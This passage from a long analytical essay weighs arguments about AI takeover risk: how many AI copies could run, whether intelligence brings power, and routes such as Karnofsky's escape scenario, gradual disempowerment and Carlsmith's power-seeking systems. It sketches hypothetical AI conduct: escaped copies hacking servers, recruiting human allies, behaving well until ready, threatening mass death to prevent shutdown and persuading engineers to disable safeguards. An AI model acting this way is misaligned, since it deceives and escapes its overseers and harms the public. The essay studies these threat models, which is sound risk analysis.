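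Even the seven million count as workers only on tasks that the AI can do. No existing system is the human-level worker that Karnofsky had in mind. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported a test of six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from Epoch's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee.

The hardware to run AI workers in very large numbers is arriving sooner than models of human ability. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimated in October 2026 that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once using leading models, or billions using efficient open models. If models of that size reached human level, the world could run a population approaching Karnofsky's well before 2036.

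The first human-level systems might be much more expensive to run than this. *Counting AGIs* points out that a model may reach human level only by thinking at great length, checking itself and correcting mistakes that a person would not have made. If it needed 1,000 times as many tokens as a person would, the 320 million workers would fall to 320,000. One commenter replied that the system would make itself more efficient within days. Another doubted this because brilliant human researchers already work on efficiency without producing such rapid gains.

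Commenters also disputed which computers to count. *Counting AGIs* mostly counts only those that trained the system. But a company whose AI could do any remote job could outbid almost everyone else for rented computers, and a stolen copy could run anywhere. The reply was that existing contracts tie up much of the supply, so expansion would take time. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so counting the whole world's compute instead of OpenAI's would multiply the population by seven to ten, which is less than the uncertainty over what one copy is worth.

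### The country of geniuses

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects that the resources used to train a powerful AI could run millions of instances of it, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. At those speeds, two million copies would do as much thinking as 20 to 200 million people. Amodei asks readers to imagine that 50 million people, all much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, suddenly appear somewhere in the world around 2027. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asks how a national security adviser should view it. He thinks the country would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to.

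AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* used a different method and reached a similar estimate. It predicted that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6% of its compute to run about a million copies of an AI at 50 times human thinking speed, which is also equivalent to 50 million people.

These scenarios do not support Karnofsky's claim that human-level ability is enough, because each copy is far more capable than a person, as well as faster, and the copies outnumber people. Multiplying the number of copies by their speed also exaggerates what they could do. Amodei notes that the physical world may limit them. For example, a copy that thinks 100 times faster than a biologist still has to wait for cells to grow.

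### Parity with one person and parity with everyone

An AI system reaches parity with an individual when it can do what one person can do. AI systems reach parity of total labour when together they can do as much as all the people in some line of work. Only the second threshold depends on how many copies there are.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* measures total AI research effort by the number of remote human researchers who would make the same contribution. In early 2025, the compute available for running models was growing about 2.5 times a year, and each unit of compute could run ten times as many copies of equal ability as a year earlier. If both trends continued, the AI population would grow 25-fold every year, while human research effort grows by about 4%.

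The paper imagines starting with 100,000 AI researchers at the level of human experts. If their number grew 25-fold each year, they would outnumber the world's ten million or so human researchers in about 17 months, and all eight billion living people about two years after that. If it grew fivefold each year, the paper's cautious figure for the decade after parity, they would take nearly three years to outnumber human researchers and just over four more to outnumber all living people.

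The claim that AI research effort is growing 600 times faster than human research effort compares annual growth rates of 2,400% and 4%. Comparing doubling times instead gives a smaller but still enormous ratio of about 80, because AI effort doubles in under three months and human effort in nearly 18 years.

More recent data suggest that the trends have continued. The world's AI compute grew 2.6-fold in a year, and the capacity to run AI agents on it grew 4.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* in November 2026. Epoch AI also found that the cost of a given level of AI performance had been falling 13-fold a year since 2023, although some of that reflects cheaper chips rather than better software.

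Either threshold could come first. If one human-level system took up a whole data centre, AI would have matched an individual but added almost nothing to the world's labour. Specialised systems can do a great deal of work without matching an individual. DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, in some ways the equivalent of millions of years of experimental work, but it cannot do a biologist's job.

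Karnofsky's argument depends on both kinds of parity, and the second has to extend well beyond research. AI systems that together did more work than ten million researchers would transform science, but they would not necessarily control farms, factories or armies.

### Whether the copies would act together

Copies of one model have the same training, so if one is misaligned, the others probably are too. They should also be good at predicting each other. But identical copies can have conflicting goals. Two copies trading for rival banks, for example, would compete if each tried to make the most money for its own employer. To join forces, copies would all need to aim for the same state of the world, and it is unclear whether training would give them such a goal.

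A common objection is that many companies and governments will have AI, so no group of machines could overpower the rest. Karnofsky replies that if AI systems collectively have different goals from humans and are willing to coordinate, only their total numbers and resources matter. This is true, but it assumes that the systems would share such goals and coordinate, which is the point in dispute. If 1% of 320 million copies turned against people, those 3.2 million would face nearly 317 million copies still working for humans.

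Amodei replies more convincingly that AI companies use broadly similar training methods, which could fail in similar ways, and that most systems may derive from a handful of base models. The misaligned share might then be 90% rather than 1%. He adds that even a small misaligned fraction could do great harm with technologies that favour the attacker. That may well be right, but it is a different argument, because the danger then comes from those technologies rather than from the number of machines.

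Copies would also share weaknesses, which would make them less useful than the same number of different people. If 50 people check a plan independently and each has a 10% chance of spotting its flaw, the chance that at least one of them does is over 99%. If 50 identical copies check it in the same way, they all spot the flaw or all miss it, and the chance stays at 10%. For real copies, the chance would be somewhere in between, since they see different material and their answers vary at random. A trick that fools one copy might also fool most of the others, whether they are rebelling or people have set them to guard against rebels.

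### Who controls the machines and the power supply

AI systems run on hardware that someone owns. According to Epoch AI, cloud partners own virtually all the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use. Copies of an AI system would therefore depend on a developer, a cloud company and an electricity supplier, any of which could cut them off.

Karnofsky accepts that this would make a takeover harder. If everyone could see what the AI systems were doing, people could shut down or attack the few places where most of the servers are, so the systems would first need a safe headquarters. They might use money, threats or promises to recruit human allies, who would rent servers and buy property in their own names. Or they might exploit security holes to make a company believe that its servers were busy earning profits. Until they were ready, they would mostly behave well, just as people planning a revolution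 tend to avoid isolated attacks that are bound to fail. Karnofsky therefore expects some warning signs but doubts that they would come in time.

Karnofsky also suggests that a huge population of copies could live in a small space, perhaps underground, but their electricity use would be hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI's computers were equivalent to 1.7 million H100 chips at the end of 2025 and drew 1.9 gigawatts. At full speed, they could run about 34 million of Karnofsky's copies, at 57 watts each. A million copies would need 57 megawatts, about as much as 45,000 American homes. In practice they would need several times more, because chips that serve AI models run well below full speed. More efficient models would need less power, and a headquarters that looked like an ordinary data centre would not need to be underground.

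Karnofsky thinks that allowing only a few copies might not help, because the unused computers would be what the researcher Carl Shulman calls "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". One escaped copy could break into some servers, copy itself, recruit a few people, earn money and rent more machines. It would have many machines to target, since even the five best-resourced AI developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. But in this scenario the danger starts with a single copy that is very good at hacking and hiding, and there are large numbers of copies only if it succeeds.

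### Whether so many workers would be useful

A manager who suddenly received a million new employees would struggle to divide up the work, put the tasks in order and stop people from duplicating each other's efforts. Even a thousand analysts are not easy to organise, though a million drones watching a city might be. But some human-level AIs could manage the others, and companies that had been automating for years would have had time to prepare. Research may be easier to divide among many workers than most office work, though a later section discusses the limits.

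Turning work into wealth also takes time. A new drug earns nothing until it has gone through trials and been approved by a regulator, however many copies helped design it. Karnofsky's examples of highly paid work also become less convincing at this scale. Traders make money by noticing what others have missed, and 100 million copies of the same trader would all notice the same things. Pay for remote work would fall sharply if hundreds of millions of new workers offered to do it. Copies have no families to feed, so they could accept very low pay, but they would then take longer to buy computers for the next billion copies.

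These problems make it less likely that the copies could get rich quickly on their own, but they matter less if a government provides the organisation. At 2021 prices, 10<sup>30</sup> operations would have cost about $10 trillion, roughly a tenth of a year's world output. Costs have fallen since, but Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025) forecasts that the largest models of 2030 will require hundreds of billions of dollars. States may well pay for projects of that size, especially if they fear that a rival will succeed first.

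A state in that position might put the copies to work on weapons and surveillance, in fortified sites with their own power supply. The copies would then have a base defended by people, without having to deceive or bribe anyone to get it. A few million copies placed there could be more dangerous than a billion doing office work on rented servers.

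## Whether greater intelligence brings power over people

A gap in intelligence endangers people only if it gives machines power, meaning the ability to change the world to suit their goals, including by controlling what people do. Writers on AI risk often go from "more intelligent" to "able to prevail" in a single sentence, using an analogy instead of an argument.

The claim that greater intelligence brings power can look true by definition if intelligence means the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel recalls giving that definition in a conversation. The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel conceded that he had basically defined power, and that his definition would make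 Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived.

Legg and Hutter's definition is worded almost the same way but avoids the problem, because their measure starts every agent from the same position. A president who took their test could not use the army or the civil service. When agents start out equal, the more intelligent one can be expected to do better. But machines and people will not start out equal, because people own the land, the weapons, the power stations and the computers that the machines run on. The risk argument therefore needs a stronger claim, that a large advantage in intelligence can make up for a disadvantage in almost everything else. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, sees no theoretical reason to expect this. Most of the evidence offered on either side consists of four analogies.

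### Gorillas

In *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019) calls the prospect of machines more intelligent than humans the gorilla problem. Millions of years ago, the ancestors of today's gorillas gave rise to the line that led to humans, and gorillas' survival now depends on what humans allow. Gorillas are far stronger than people, which suggests that humans' power over them comes from intelligence.

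The timing counts against this explanation, at least in its simple form. People with brains like ours have existed for roughly 300,000 years, but they have threatened gorillas with extinction only very recently. Individual intelligence did not change much in between, while the number of people, their stored knowledge and their ability to work together all grew. Grace compares Alice, a genius of the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American of this century. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob's power comes mostly from other people's intelligence. Grace also notes that elephants are much more intelligent than gnats but have not defeated them.

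Storing up knowledge also takes intelligence. *AI is not normal technology* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that people could not have developed technology without being intelligent. Gorillas would not have built a library even with another 300,000 years. But this shows only that intelligence was necessary. Humans also needed a very long time and a great many people to gain control over other species.

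Machines might not have to wait so long, because they can read what people have already written. Grace's best guess is that AI systems will be better than people at absorbing knowledge and at coordinating. If so, correcting the analogy may not change the conclusion much. Some knowledge is harder for machines to get, because people also learn by copying habits and by using factories whose design nobody has fully written down. The power a person gets from society also depends on having a job, legal rights and people who listen, and humans could refuse to give these to machines. Gorillas never had that choice with humans, and they did not design humans, own the human food supply or get to use human tools to keep up.

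### Chess with a piece missing

Chess allows a cleaner comparison between skill and resources, because a strong player can give "odds" by starting without a knight or even a queen. The Elo rating system predicts the stronger player's average score per game, counting a draw as half a win:

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

Here $d$ is the player's lead in rating points. A master who leads a club player by 800 points should score 99%. Suppose that starting without a knight is equivalent to losing 600 rating points, and starting without a queen to losing 1,200. (Both figures are invented, and the real values vary with the strength of the players.) Without a knight, the master's effective lead falls to 200 points and the expected score to 76%. Without a queen, the master is effectively 400 points behind and should score only 9%. To be the favourite in that case, the master would need a rating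 lead of more than 1,200 points.

So skill can make up for missing resources. But in a contest between a superintelligent machine and people, nobody knows how much extra intelligence would make up for not controlling a resource such as a power grid.

Chess is a clear but misleading example of intelligence bringing power, because the two sides differ only in skill and pieces. Patel points out that games like Go and Diplomacy exist to isolate and reward strategic reasoning. A club player facing a chess master cannot get outside help, refuse to play or disable the opponent.

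Expertise takes practice as well as intelligence. Kaj Sotala, a researcher on AI risk, reviews the study of human expertise in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016). Experts become reliable when they face the same kind of task repeatedly and quickly find out whether they were right. Chess masters and weather forecasters work under such conditions, but stockbrokers and intelligence analysts mostly do not. A machine that tried to take control of the world would be closer to the analyst, since it could not rehearse the whole plan and people might shut it down after the first failure. It could still practise parts of the plan, such as hacking and negotiation, which both offer thousands of chances to try again.

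### Small armies in the Americas

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and two years later the Aztec capital fell. Francisco Pizarro had 168 men when he captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) uses these conquests to argue that a small group with a moderate advantage can take over a much larger society.

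There is no reason to think that the Spaniards were more intelligent than the people they conquered. They had steel, horses, ocean-going ships and experience from earlier conquests in the Caribbean. Smallpox swept through the Aztec capital in 1520 and killed the emperor Cuitláhuac. Tens of thousands of warriors from Tlaxcala and other states hostile to the Aztecs fought alongside Cortés. Pizarro arrived at the end of an Inca civil war.

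The famous conquests are the ones that succeeded. Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and four survived. The last independent Maya kingdom held out against the Spanish until 1697.

The Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires are therefore poor evidence about intelligence. They do help to answer the objection that machines could never win because humanity has far more people and resources. Both empires had far more people and wealth than the invaders, but their members and neighbours were not united, and most of Cortés's army came from peoples who hoped to use him against their rivals. A machine with few resources of its own might find human allies in the same way.

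### Brilliant people without power

The fourth analogy counts against the idea that greater intelligence brings power over people. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty and lies in an unmarked grave. Patel writes that physicists do not run the world, because power comes mainly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. Grace adds that people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, and that Mensa, the society for people with very high IQs, is not a major force in politics.

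Brilliant people differ from powerful ones in more than their intelligence. Most physicists would rather do physics than run a country, so their lack of power is weak evidence of what an equally able agent could do if it wanted power. One reader of Patel's essay asked whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. The most powerful people may not be the most intelligent, but that shows only that other traits matter too. *AI is not normal technology* adds that powerful people get as much intelligence as they can in the only way available to them, by hiring the physicists.

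Grace doubts another common reply, that people are too much alike for such comparisons to tell us anything. In chess, about 2,000 rating points separate the best players from the worst, while an amateur is perhaps 400 to 2,800 points better than someone who moves at random, so the human range is not tiny compared with the gap between an amateur and random play. Much of that range comes from practice, though, and comparing people cannot show what happens far above the top of the human range.

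The Manhattan Project is a more useful case because it shows how much one very capable person adds to a large effort. The project took around 100,000 people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the most gifted mathematicians of the century. Grace concludes that a machine somewhat more intelligent than a person should not be able to outdo the technology of a whole society, just as von Neumann could not have built the bomb alone.

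In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) argue that existing work already addresses Grace's objections or that a slight change to the argument removes them. Here the change would be to compare humanity with a whole population of machines, as Patel also does. Trevithick died poor, but Britain had many people like him and built an empire. Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else through ordinary commerce. Even then, the machines might resemble Trevithick more than Britain. If they receive no wages and their owners keep the profits, they could produce enormous wealth without controlling any of it.

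### Bostrom's superpowers and Sotala's lower bar

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* tries to identify which abilities would bring power. It lists six tasks and says that a system that excels at one of them by a wide enough margin has the corresponding "superpower". The last column of this table is not Bostrom's and gives something that each superpower would still require.

| Superpower | What it could bring | What it would still require |
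|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Greater ability of every kind | Computers and a chance to alter itself |
| Strategising | Plans that work against intelligent opponents | Good information about those opponents |
| Social manipulation | Human allies, favourable decisions by governments | People who listen and can deliver |
| Hacking | Stolen money and computers, control of infrastructure | Flaws that nobody has fixed |
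| Technology research | New weapons and means of surveillance | Laboratories, factories and time for tests |
| Economic productivity | Wealth to buy hardware and influence | Ownership, or a person willing to hold the money |

A system could use one superpower to gain another. If it were very good at hacking, it could steal the computers it needs to improve itself, and if it could earn money, it could pay for laboratories. Bostrom worries that a system could keep gaining superpowers this way until it had a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other respects large enough for complete world domination.

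Sotala later argued that a catastrophe would take much less power. In *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2018), he defined a major strategic advantage as one large enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society, and he counted at least ten million deaths as a catastrophe. A country with a large nuclear arsenal already has that much power, though it could not conquer the world.

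The lower bar makes step 3 easier to defend, but it also supports a weaker conclusion. The Second World War killed tens of millions of people, and humanity did not permanently lose control of its future. Something more has to happen for a major strategic advantage to lead to permanent loss of control. For instance, a system might use the threat of mass death to stop people from shutting it down while it becomes stronger. The next section discusses how far ahead a system would have to be to gain either kind of advantage.

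### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, argue that we should stop talking about intelligence and focus on power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern humans are biologically almost the same as their distant ancestors but can alter the planet's climate, so by this standard we are already "superintelligent" compared with people who had no technology.

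Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. Loss of control also requires capable systems to gain great power and use it against people. Those who worry about superintelligence tend to think AI can't be stopped from gaining that power, and hope alignment will prevent AI from using it against people. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep AI from gaining the power. They propose audits, monitoring, circuit breakers that halt a system when it crosses a safety limit, and the security rule of "least privilege", which gives a system access only to what its task requires.

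Sienicki and Sienicki express the same distinction as a formula:

$$\mathcal{P}_{\text{effective}} = F(c, a, r, d, k; \eta)$$

Sienicki and Sienicki describe a system's effective power as a function $F$ of its cognitive abilities $c$, its autonomy $a$, the resources it can reach $r$, the authority people have delegated to it $d$, its coordination with others $k$, and its surroundings $\eta$, including institutions and safeguards. They do not specify $F$, so nobody can use it to calculate a system's power, but the list of terms helps to identify where people disagree. If people can hold autonomy, resources and authority down while ability rises, power need not rise with it. But if a more able system can raise the other terms by itself, by earning money, winning trust or finding security holes, then its capability brings power and the two are hard to separate. Sienicki and Sienicki also note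 that a system may have more technical access than its formal authority allows, and that it can influence a person who holds the authority it lacks.

People may also hand power to AI voluntarily. Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to discourage this, because poorly controlled AI would make too many errors to be good business. Grace similarly argues that employers who cannot tell whether a system is trustworthy may prefer a less capable alternative that is. *AI is not normal technology* replies that the leading companies are in a race, that armed forces already use AI, and that many people let it answer their messages. The military example is the strongest of these objections, because Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis and a transfer of power would matter most in armies.

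Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that AI can be more intelligent, in any useful sense, than people who have AI to help them. Their critic calls this true by construction, since any improvement in the machine also counts as an improvement in the team. In chess, teams of humans and computers beat computers alone for some years, but by about 2013 the humans no longer added anything. Narayanan and Kapoor consider chess a special case because speed is decisive there. The critic offers protein structure prediction as a counterexample. Human methods had stalled at about 40% accuracy, and DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90% for reasons that had little to do with speed.

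Grace makes the point more carefully. A person with a calculator is slower than someone who can multiply in their head, which matters at the supermarket but hardly at all when buying a house. Similarly, people with good AI tools might keep up with an independent AI on large, slow decisions but fall behind on fast ones. This assumes that the tools are aligned with their users. If the same fault in training has misaligned the tools too, people using them are in a weaker position than they appear to be.

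Grace rewrites the whole argument for AI risk with "corporation" in place of "AI". Corporations pursue goals, can do far more than any individual, seek power and do not share all our values, yet few people expect them to end humanity. One can object that corporations consist of people, who can refuse orders or go to the police. That seems a good answer, but it implies that superior ability is not enough by itself, and that corporations have been restrained by their dependence on people.

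### Limits on prediction

Power over a complicated world depends partly on predicting the effects of one's actions. The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, whom Sotala quotes, argued in 2016 that uncertainty grows so quickly as we look further ahead that extra computation soon stops helping, which limits how intelligent any decision can be.

Weather forecasting shows how severe the limit can be. Suppose that the error in a forecast doubles every two days. Halving the error in the initial measurements would then keep the forecast useful for two more days. Measurements a thousand times more accurate would add only about 20 days, because ten doublings increase the error about a thousandfold. The same limit would apply to a superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues, too, say that even an AI far beyond human level would not be omnipotent.

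Sotala replies that a limit on prediction does not mean that people are anywhere near it. The evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting contest with questions such as whether Greece would leave the European Union by a certain date. The project scored forecasts from 0 (perfect) to 2, with random guessing at 0.5. After the first year, the best participants, known as superforecasters, scored 0.25, and the others scored 0.37. The superforecasters were more accurate 300 days ahead than the others were 100 days ahead, and they outperformed professional analysts who had access to classified information. Most had no special knowledge of the subjects. They were better at thinking through what would have to happen for the answer to be yes or no.

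Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that trained people are already close to the limit of how well geopolitical events can be forecast, and they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform them, particularly teams of them. *AI is not normal technology* counts this prediction as nearly refuted, because language models have passed the median member of the public and the Forecasting Research Institute extrapolates that they will match superforecasters by mid-2027. But matching superforecasters would not refute the prediction, which would still hold if the models then stopped improving.

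Even if there were a firm limit on forecasting, better decisions would still be possible. Sotala cites the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who class poker and warfare as uncertain but still open to skill. A poker player cannot know the next card, but the best moves reliably improve the odds. A system seeking power could likewise improve its odds by keeping several plans open and changing course faster than its opponents, without predicting the outcome.

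### Why the returns differ by domain

Extra intelligence helps most where there is plenty of room to improve on human performance and where thinking is the slow part. Grace calls this room headroom. Noughts and crosses, her example, has none, because a machine cannot beat a careful person at it. Results from 2026 show that the benefit varies widely even among tasks that sound equally useful for gaining power.

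Codebreaking is near the end of the range where tasks favour greater intelligence. HAWK is an experimental method for signing digital messages, designed to withstand attack by quantum computers. Researchers at Leiden University helped develop it, according to the university's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). Experts had examined it for two years as a candidate for a US standard. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the model Claude Mythos Preview found a much better attack in 60 hours, for about $100,000. The researcher working with the model was not an expert in this branch of cryptography and mostly gave advice on managing the project. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2<sup>64</sup> steps to 2<sup>38</sup>, a factor of about 67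 million.

In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green observes that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics. The model applied well-known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before. It could also check its result by running the attack on a computer to see whether it recovered a key.

The same model also sped up the best attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, by a factor of 200 to 800. This second result took much longer to confirm than the first because the attack is far too large to run. The model found the method in a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. The full cipher remains unbroken. Green expects ciphers like AES to hold up fairly well against greater intelligence, because their designers deliberately made them messy and hard to untangle.

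Neither discovery gave anyone power. No one was using HAWK, and its designers could restore its security by doubling the size of the keys, though this would make it much less appealing. But if banks already relied on a system with a hidden flaw, whoever found the flaw first could get in without permission. In cryptography, a lead in intelligence can quickly turn into power, but the power lasts only until the defenders learn of the flaw.

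Persuasion matters more to the argument, since a system that could talk people into anything would not need resources of its own. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people rate their agreement with a British policy before and after a written conversation. Elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted opinion by 8.3 percentage points compared with a neutral chat, and AI shifted it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. After the debaters had trained against the AI that beat them, its lead was still 4.1 points. In a separate experiment, AI raised more than three times as much money for charity as professional canvassers did. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that language models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

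The AI seems to have outperformed the trained debaters by writing more, and faster. The debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about a minute and a half, while the AI wrote 294 words almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, its lead disappeared, though nobody would impose those limits in a real campaign. This suggests that the AI could supply far more facts and arguments than a person could, but had no deeper insight into how to change people's minds.

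People can partly protect themselves against this kind of persuasion. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that telling people that a chatbot intended to persuade them made it less persuasive on all 60 political issues tested, by an estimated two points or more on each. That protection depends on someone giving the warning, and a system plotting against people would have a strong reason not to give it.

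Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests, but none of these experiments asked people to do something that was clearly against theirs. They had already objected that people often give small sums to charity anyway. *AI is not normal technology* cites suicides that followed long conversations with chatbots. Those cases are serious evidence of harm to vulnerable people, but they do not show whether a machine could persuade an engineer to disable a safeguard, or whether it could do so more easily than a skilled human fraudster.

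In much of science, thinking is only part of the work. Grace describes a possible future in which AI makes research extremely fast only in fields where thinking had been the main bottleneck, and medicine is not one of them. Suppose a project needs 40 weeks of thinking and 60 weeks in the laboratory. A machine that thinks a hundred times faster would finish the thinking in under three days, but the project would still take more than 60 weeks.

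The need for physical experiments limits how quickly a more intelligent machine could produce new medicines or weapons, though less so where simulation can replace experiments or robots can run many at once. This limit offers little protection in fields like software, where a machine can test an idea in seconds.

### The form of the inference that survives

More intelligent beings do not always prevail over less intelligent ones. Elephants are smarter than gnats but do not rule them, the steam-engine pioneer Richard Trevithick died poor, and a chess master playing without a queen usually loses to a competent club player.

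A more modest claim is much easier to defend. If AI systems together surpass human organisations at the tasks that bring power, and have ways to act in the world and aims that call for power, they can gain power over people who do not prevent it. A large lead in ability can make up for some lack of money, allies and legal rights, and can help a system get them. Nobody has shown that it could make up for lacking all of them at once. But people are already giving AI systems money to spend, tasks to carry out and access to their computers, so the systems may never have to start with so little.

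## How far ahead machines must be to be dangerous

People who accept that superior ability can bring power still disagree about how much superiority would endanger humanity. Some think machines need no lead at all, others think they would have to surpass humanity as a whole, and Narayanan and Kapoor think no level of ability is dangerous in itself. They disagree so widely because they have different disasters in mind. In some, a machine defeats people who are trying to stop it, while in others people lose control without a fight because nobody needs them any more.

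### No lead at all

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could permanently lose control of its future through small improvements in AI, without a sudden jump in capability or machines plotting together. They say economies and governments serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer these institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The institutions also cannot function without people, which is easy to overlook because it has always been true. About 60% of US national output pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output, so the economy consists mostly of people producing things for other people.

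If AI systems did most of the work, people would have less influence as workers and consumers. Strikes would achieve little if employers could replace the strikers, and people without wages would have less to spend. A state that lived on taxes from AI profits would have little incentive to represent its citizens. This could happen without anyone wanting it, because a company that kept every decision under close human supervision would be slower than its rivals and might lose business to them. Companies that profited from automation could then use some of the money to influence politics in favour of automation.

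Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two kinds of disempowerment. If it is relative, people may live well on dividends or state payments while the economy grows, but they have less and less say in what it produces. If it is absolute, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to meet basic needs.

In this account, machines have to compete with people on price and quality in most jobs, but they could do so without surpassing people at any of them. An employer might replace a bookkeeper with a program that is slightly worse at the job but costs a hundredth as much, though not with one that makes serious errors in the accounts.

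Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes another route to catastrophe that requires no lead over humans. In the usual scenario, which she calls decisive, a superintelligence causes one abrupt catastrophe. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller harms from AI weaken society until it cannot recover from a shock it would once have survived. Suppose a hospital has five generators and needs two. If one breaks down each year and nobody repairs it, the lights stay on for three years. The fourth breakdown causes a blackout, although it is no worse than the first.

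In Kasirzadeh's scenario, set in 2040, no single AI system is an existential threat. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake material has made sensible public debate almost impossible, and household devices have become easy targets for hackers. An AI-driven cyberattack then blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots follow. Governments are too busy with crises at home to organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

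One would expect people to notice all this and resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that both papers show society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. They include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the process, such as a protest movement that wins new laws. People's reactions will also depend on what they expect from AI, much as a rumour that a bank is failing can cause the withdrawals that make it fail. Jedlička suggests that the expectation of superintelligence could cause social upheaval before any such system existed.

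Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. People might try to use politics to protect their place in the economy, but companies would also be using their growing wealth to influence politics, and anyone who held back from automation would be outcompeted by those who automated. In Kasirzadeh's account, some citizens resist, but this makes matters worse because governments respond to opposition to surveillance with more surveillance. Jedlička is right that neither paper shows that resistance would fail. But resistance would have to begin early, while employers still needed workers, and the early stages of relative disempowerment might look like prosperity.

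It is also hard to show that an accumulative collapse would be permanent. Earlier civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, so a failure in one region can quickly become global, as COVID-19 did. But the pandemic is evidence that a crisis can spread quickly, and the world's economies recovered from it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) cites work describing an irrecoverable collapse as possible but extremely unlikely. Gradual disempowerment avoids this difficulty because nothing has to collapse. The economy would keep running, and that might prevent people from regaining control of it.

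### Human ability in large numbers

Karnofsky sets a slightly higher threshold, which requires very large numbers of AI systems as capable as people, working together. The assumption that they would work together is the weak point. Similar training might give them similar faults, but nobody has shown that it would give them a common goal.

The number of AI copies also matters to Kulveit and colleagues, but for a different reason. Because programs are easy to copy, an employer who has automated one job can soon automate thousands like it. In their account, the copies don't have to agree on anything to push people out of the economy. A million of them could do so while working for competing firms, each doing exactly what its owner asked. The objection that copies may not coordinate therefore counts against Karnofsky's scenario but not against gradual disempowerment.

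### Superiority at the tasks that confer power

Carlsmith tried to identify the systems whose attempts to gain power would be worth taking seriously, without requiring them to be superintelligent or even to match people at most tasks. Such a system has three properties:

- **Advanced capability:** it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that confer great power today, such as hacking.
- **Agentic planning:** it makes and carries out plans to achieve objectives, using a model of the world.
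- **Strategic awareness:** its model is good enough to predict fairly accurately what would follow from gaining power over people and keeping it.

Carlsmith calls these APS systems (advanced, planning and strategically aware). Strategic awareness excludes many impressive machines, such as AlphaGo, which makes plans only about Go. A strategically aware system could predict, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off, and it would use such knowledge in its own plans. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request counts as a planner only if it does so to promote some objective it has.

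Power-seeking AI systems might actively resist correction, unlike radioactive contamination, which is merely hard to clean up. An AI system that does not seek power can do great harm, but only as much as its existing power allows, and it will not fight to keep that power when people try to stop it. Carlsmith therefore finds it much harder to see why people would fail to correct such a problem before it became existential. *Gradual Disempowerment* suggests one reason they might fail: companies and governments that profit from automation could stubbornly defend it, even if the machines did not resist.

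The three criteria probably include some systems that could never threaten humanity. Carlsmith accepts this because he would rather include too many systems than too few, and he doubts that any level of capability is both necessary and sufficient for danger. His argument therefore needs other premises to show that the systems would be dangerous. In 2021 he put the chance that APS systems would be feasible by 2070 at about 65%, and the chance that they would cause an existential catastrophe by then at about 5%. On those figures, the chance of catastrophe if the systems become feasible is 5 ÷ 65, or about 8%. A year later he raised his estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 2070 from about 5% to more than 10%.

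Developers might also choose not to build such systems. Translating a text or classifying proteins does not seem to require awareness of power, and an economy of specialised tools might be productive and safe. Carlsmith considers this possible but expects pressure to build systems that can plan and understand their situation, because they are more useful. By 2026 companies were selling agents that carry out long tasks independently, which supports his expectation.

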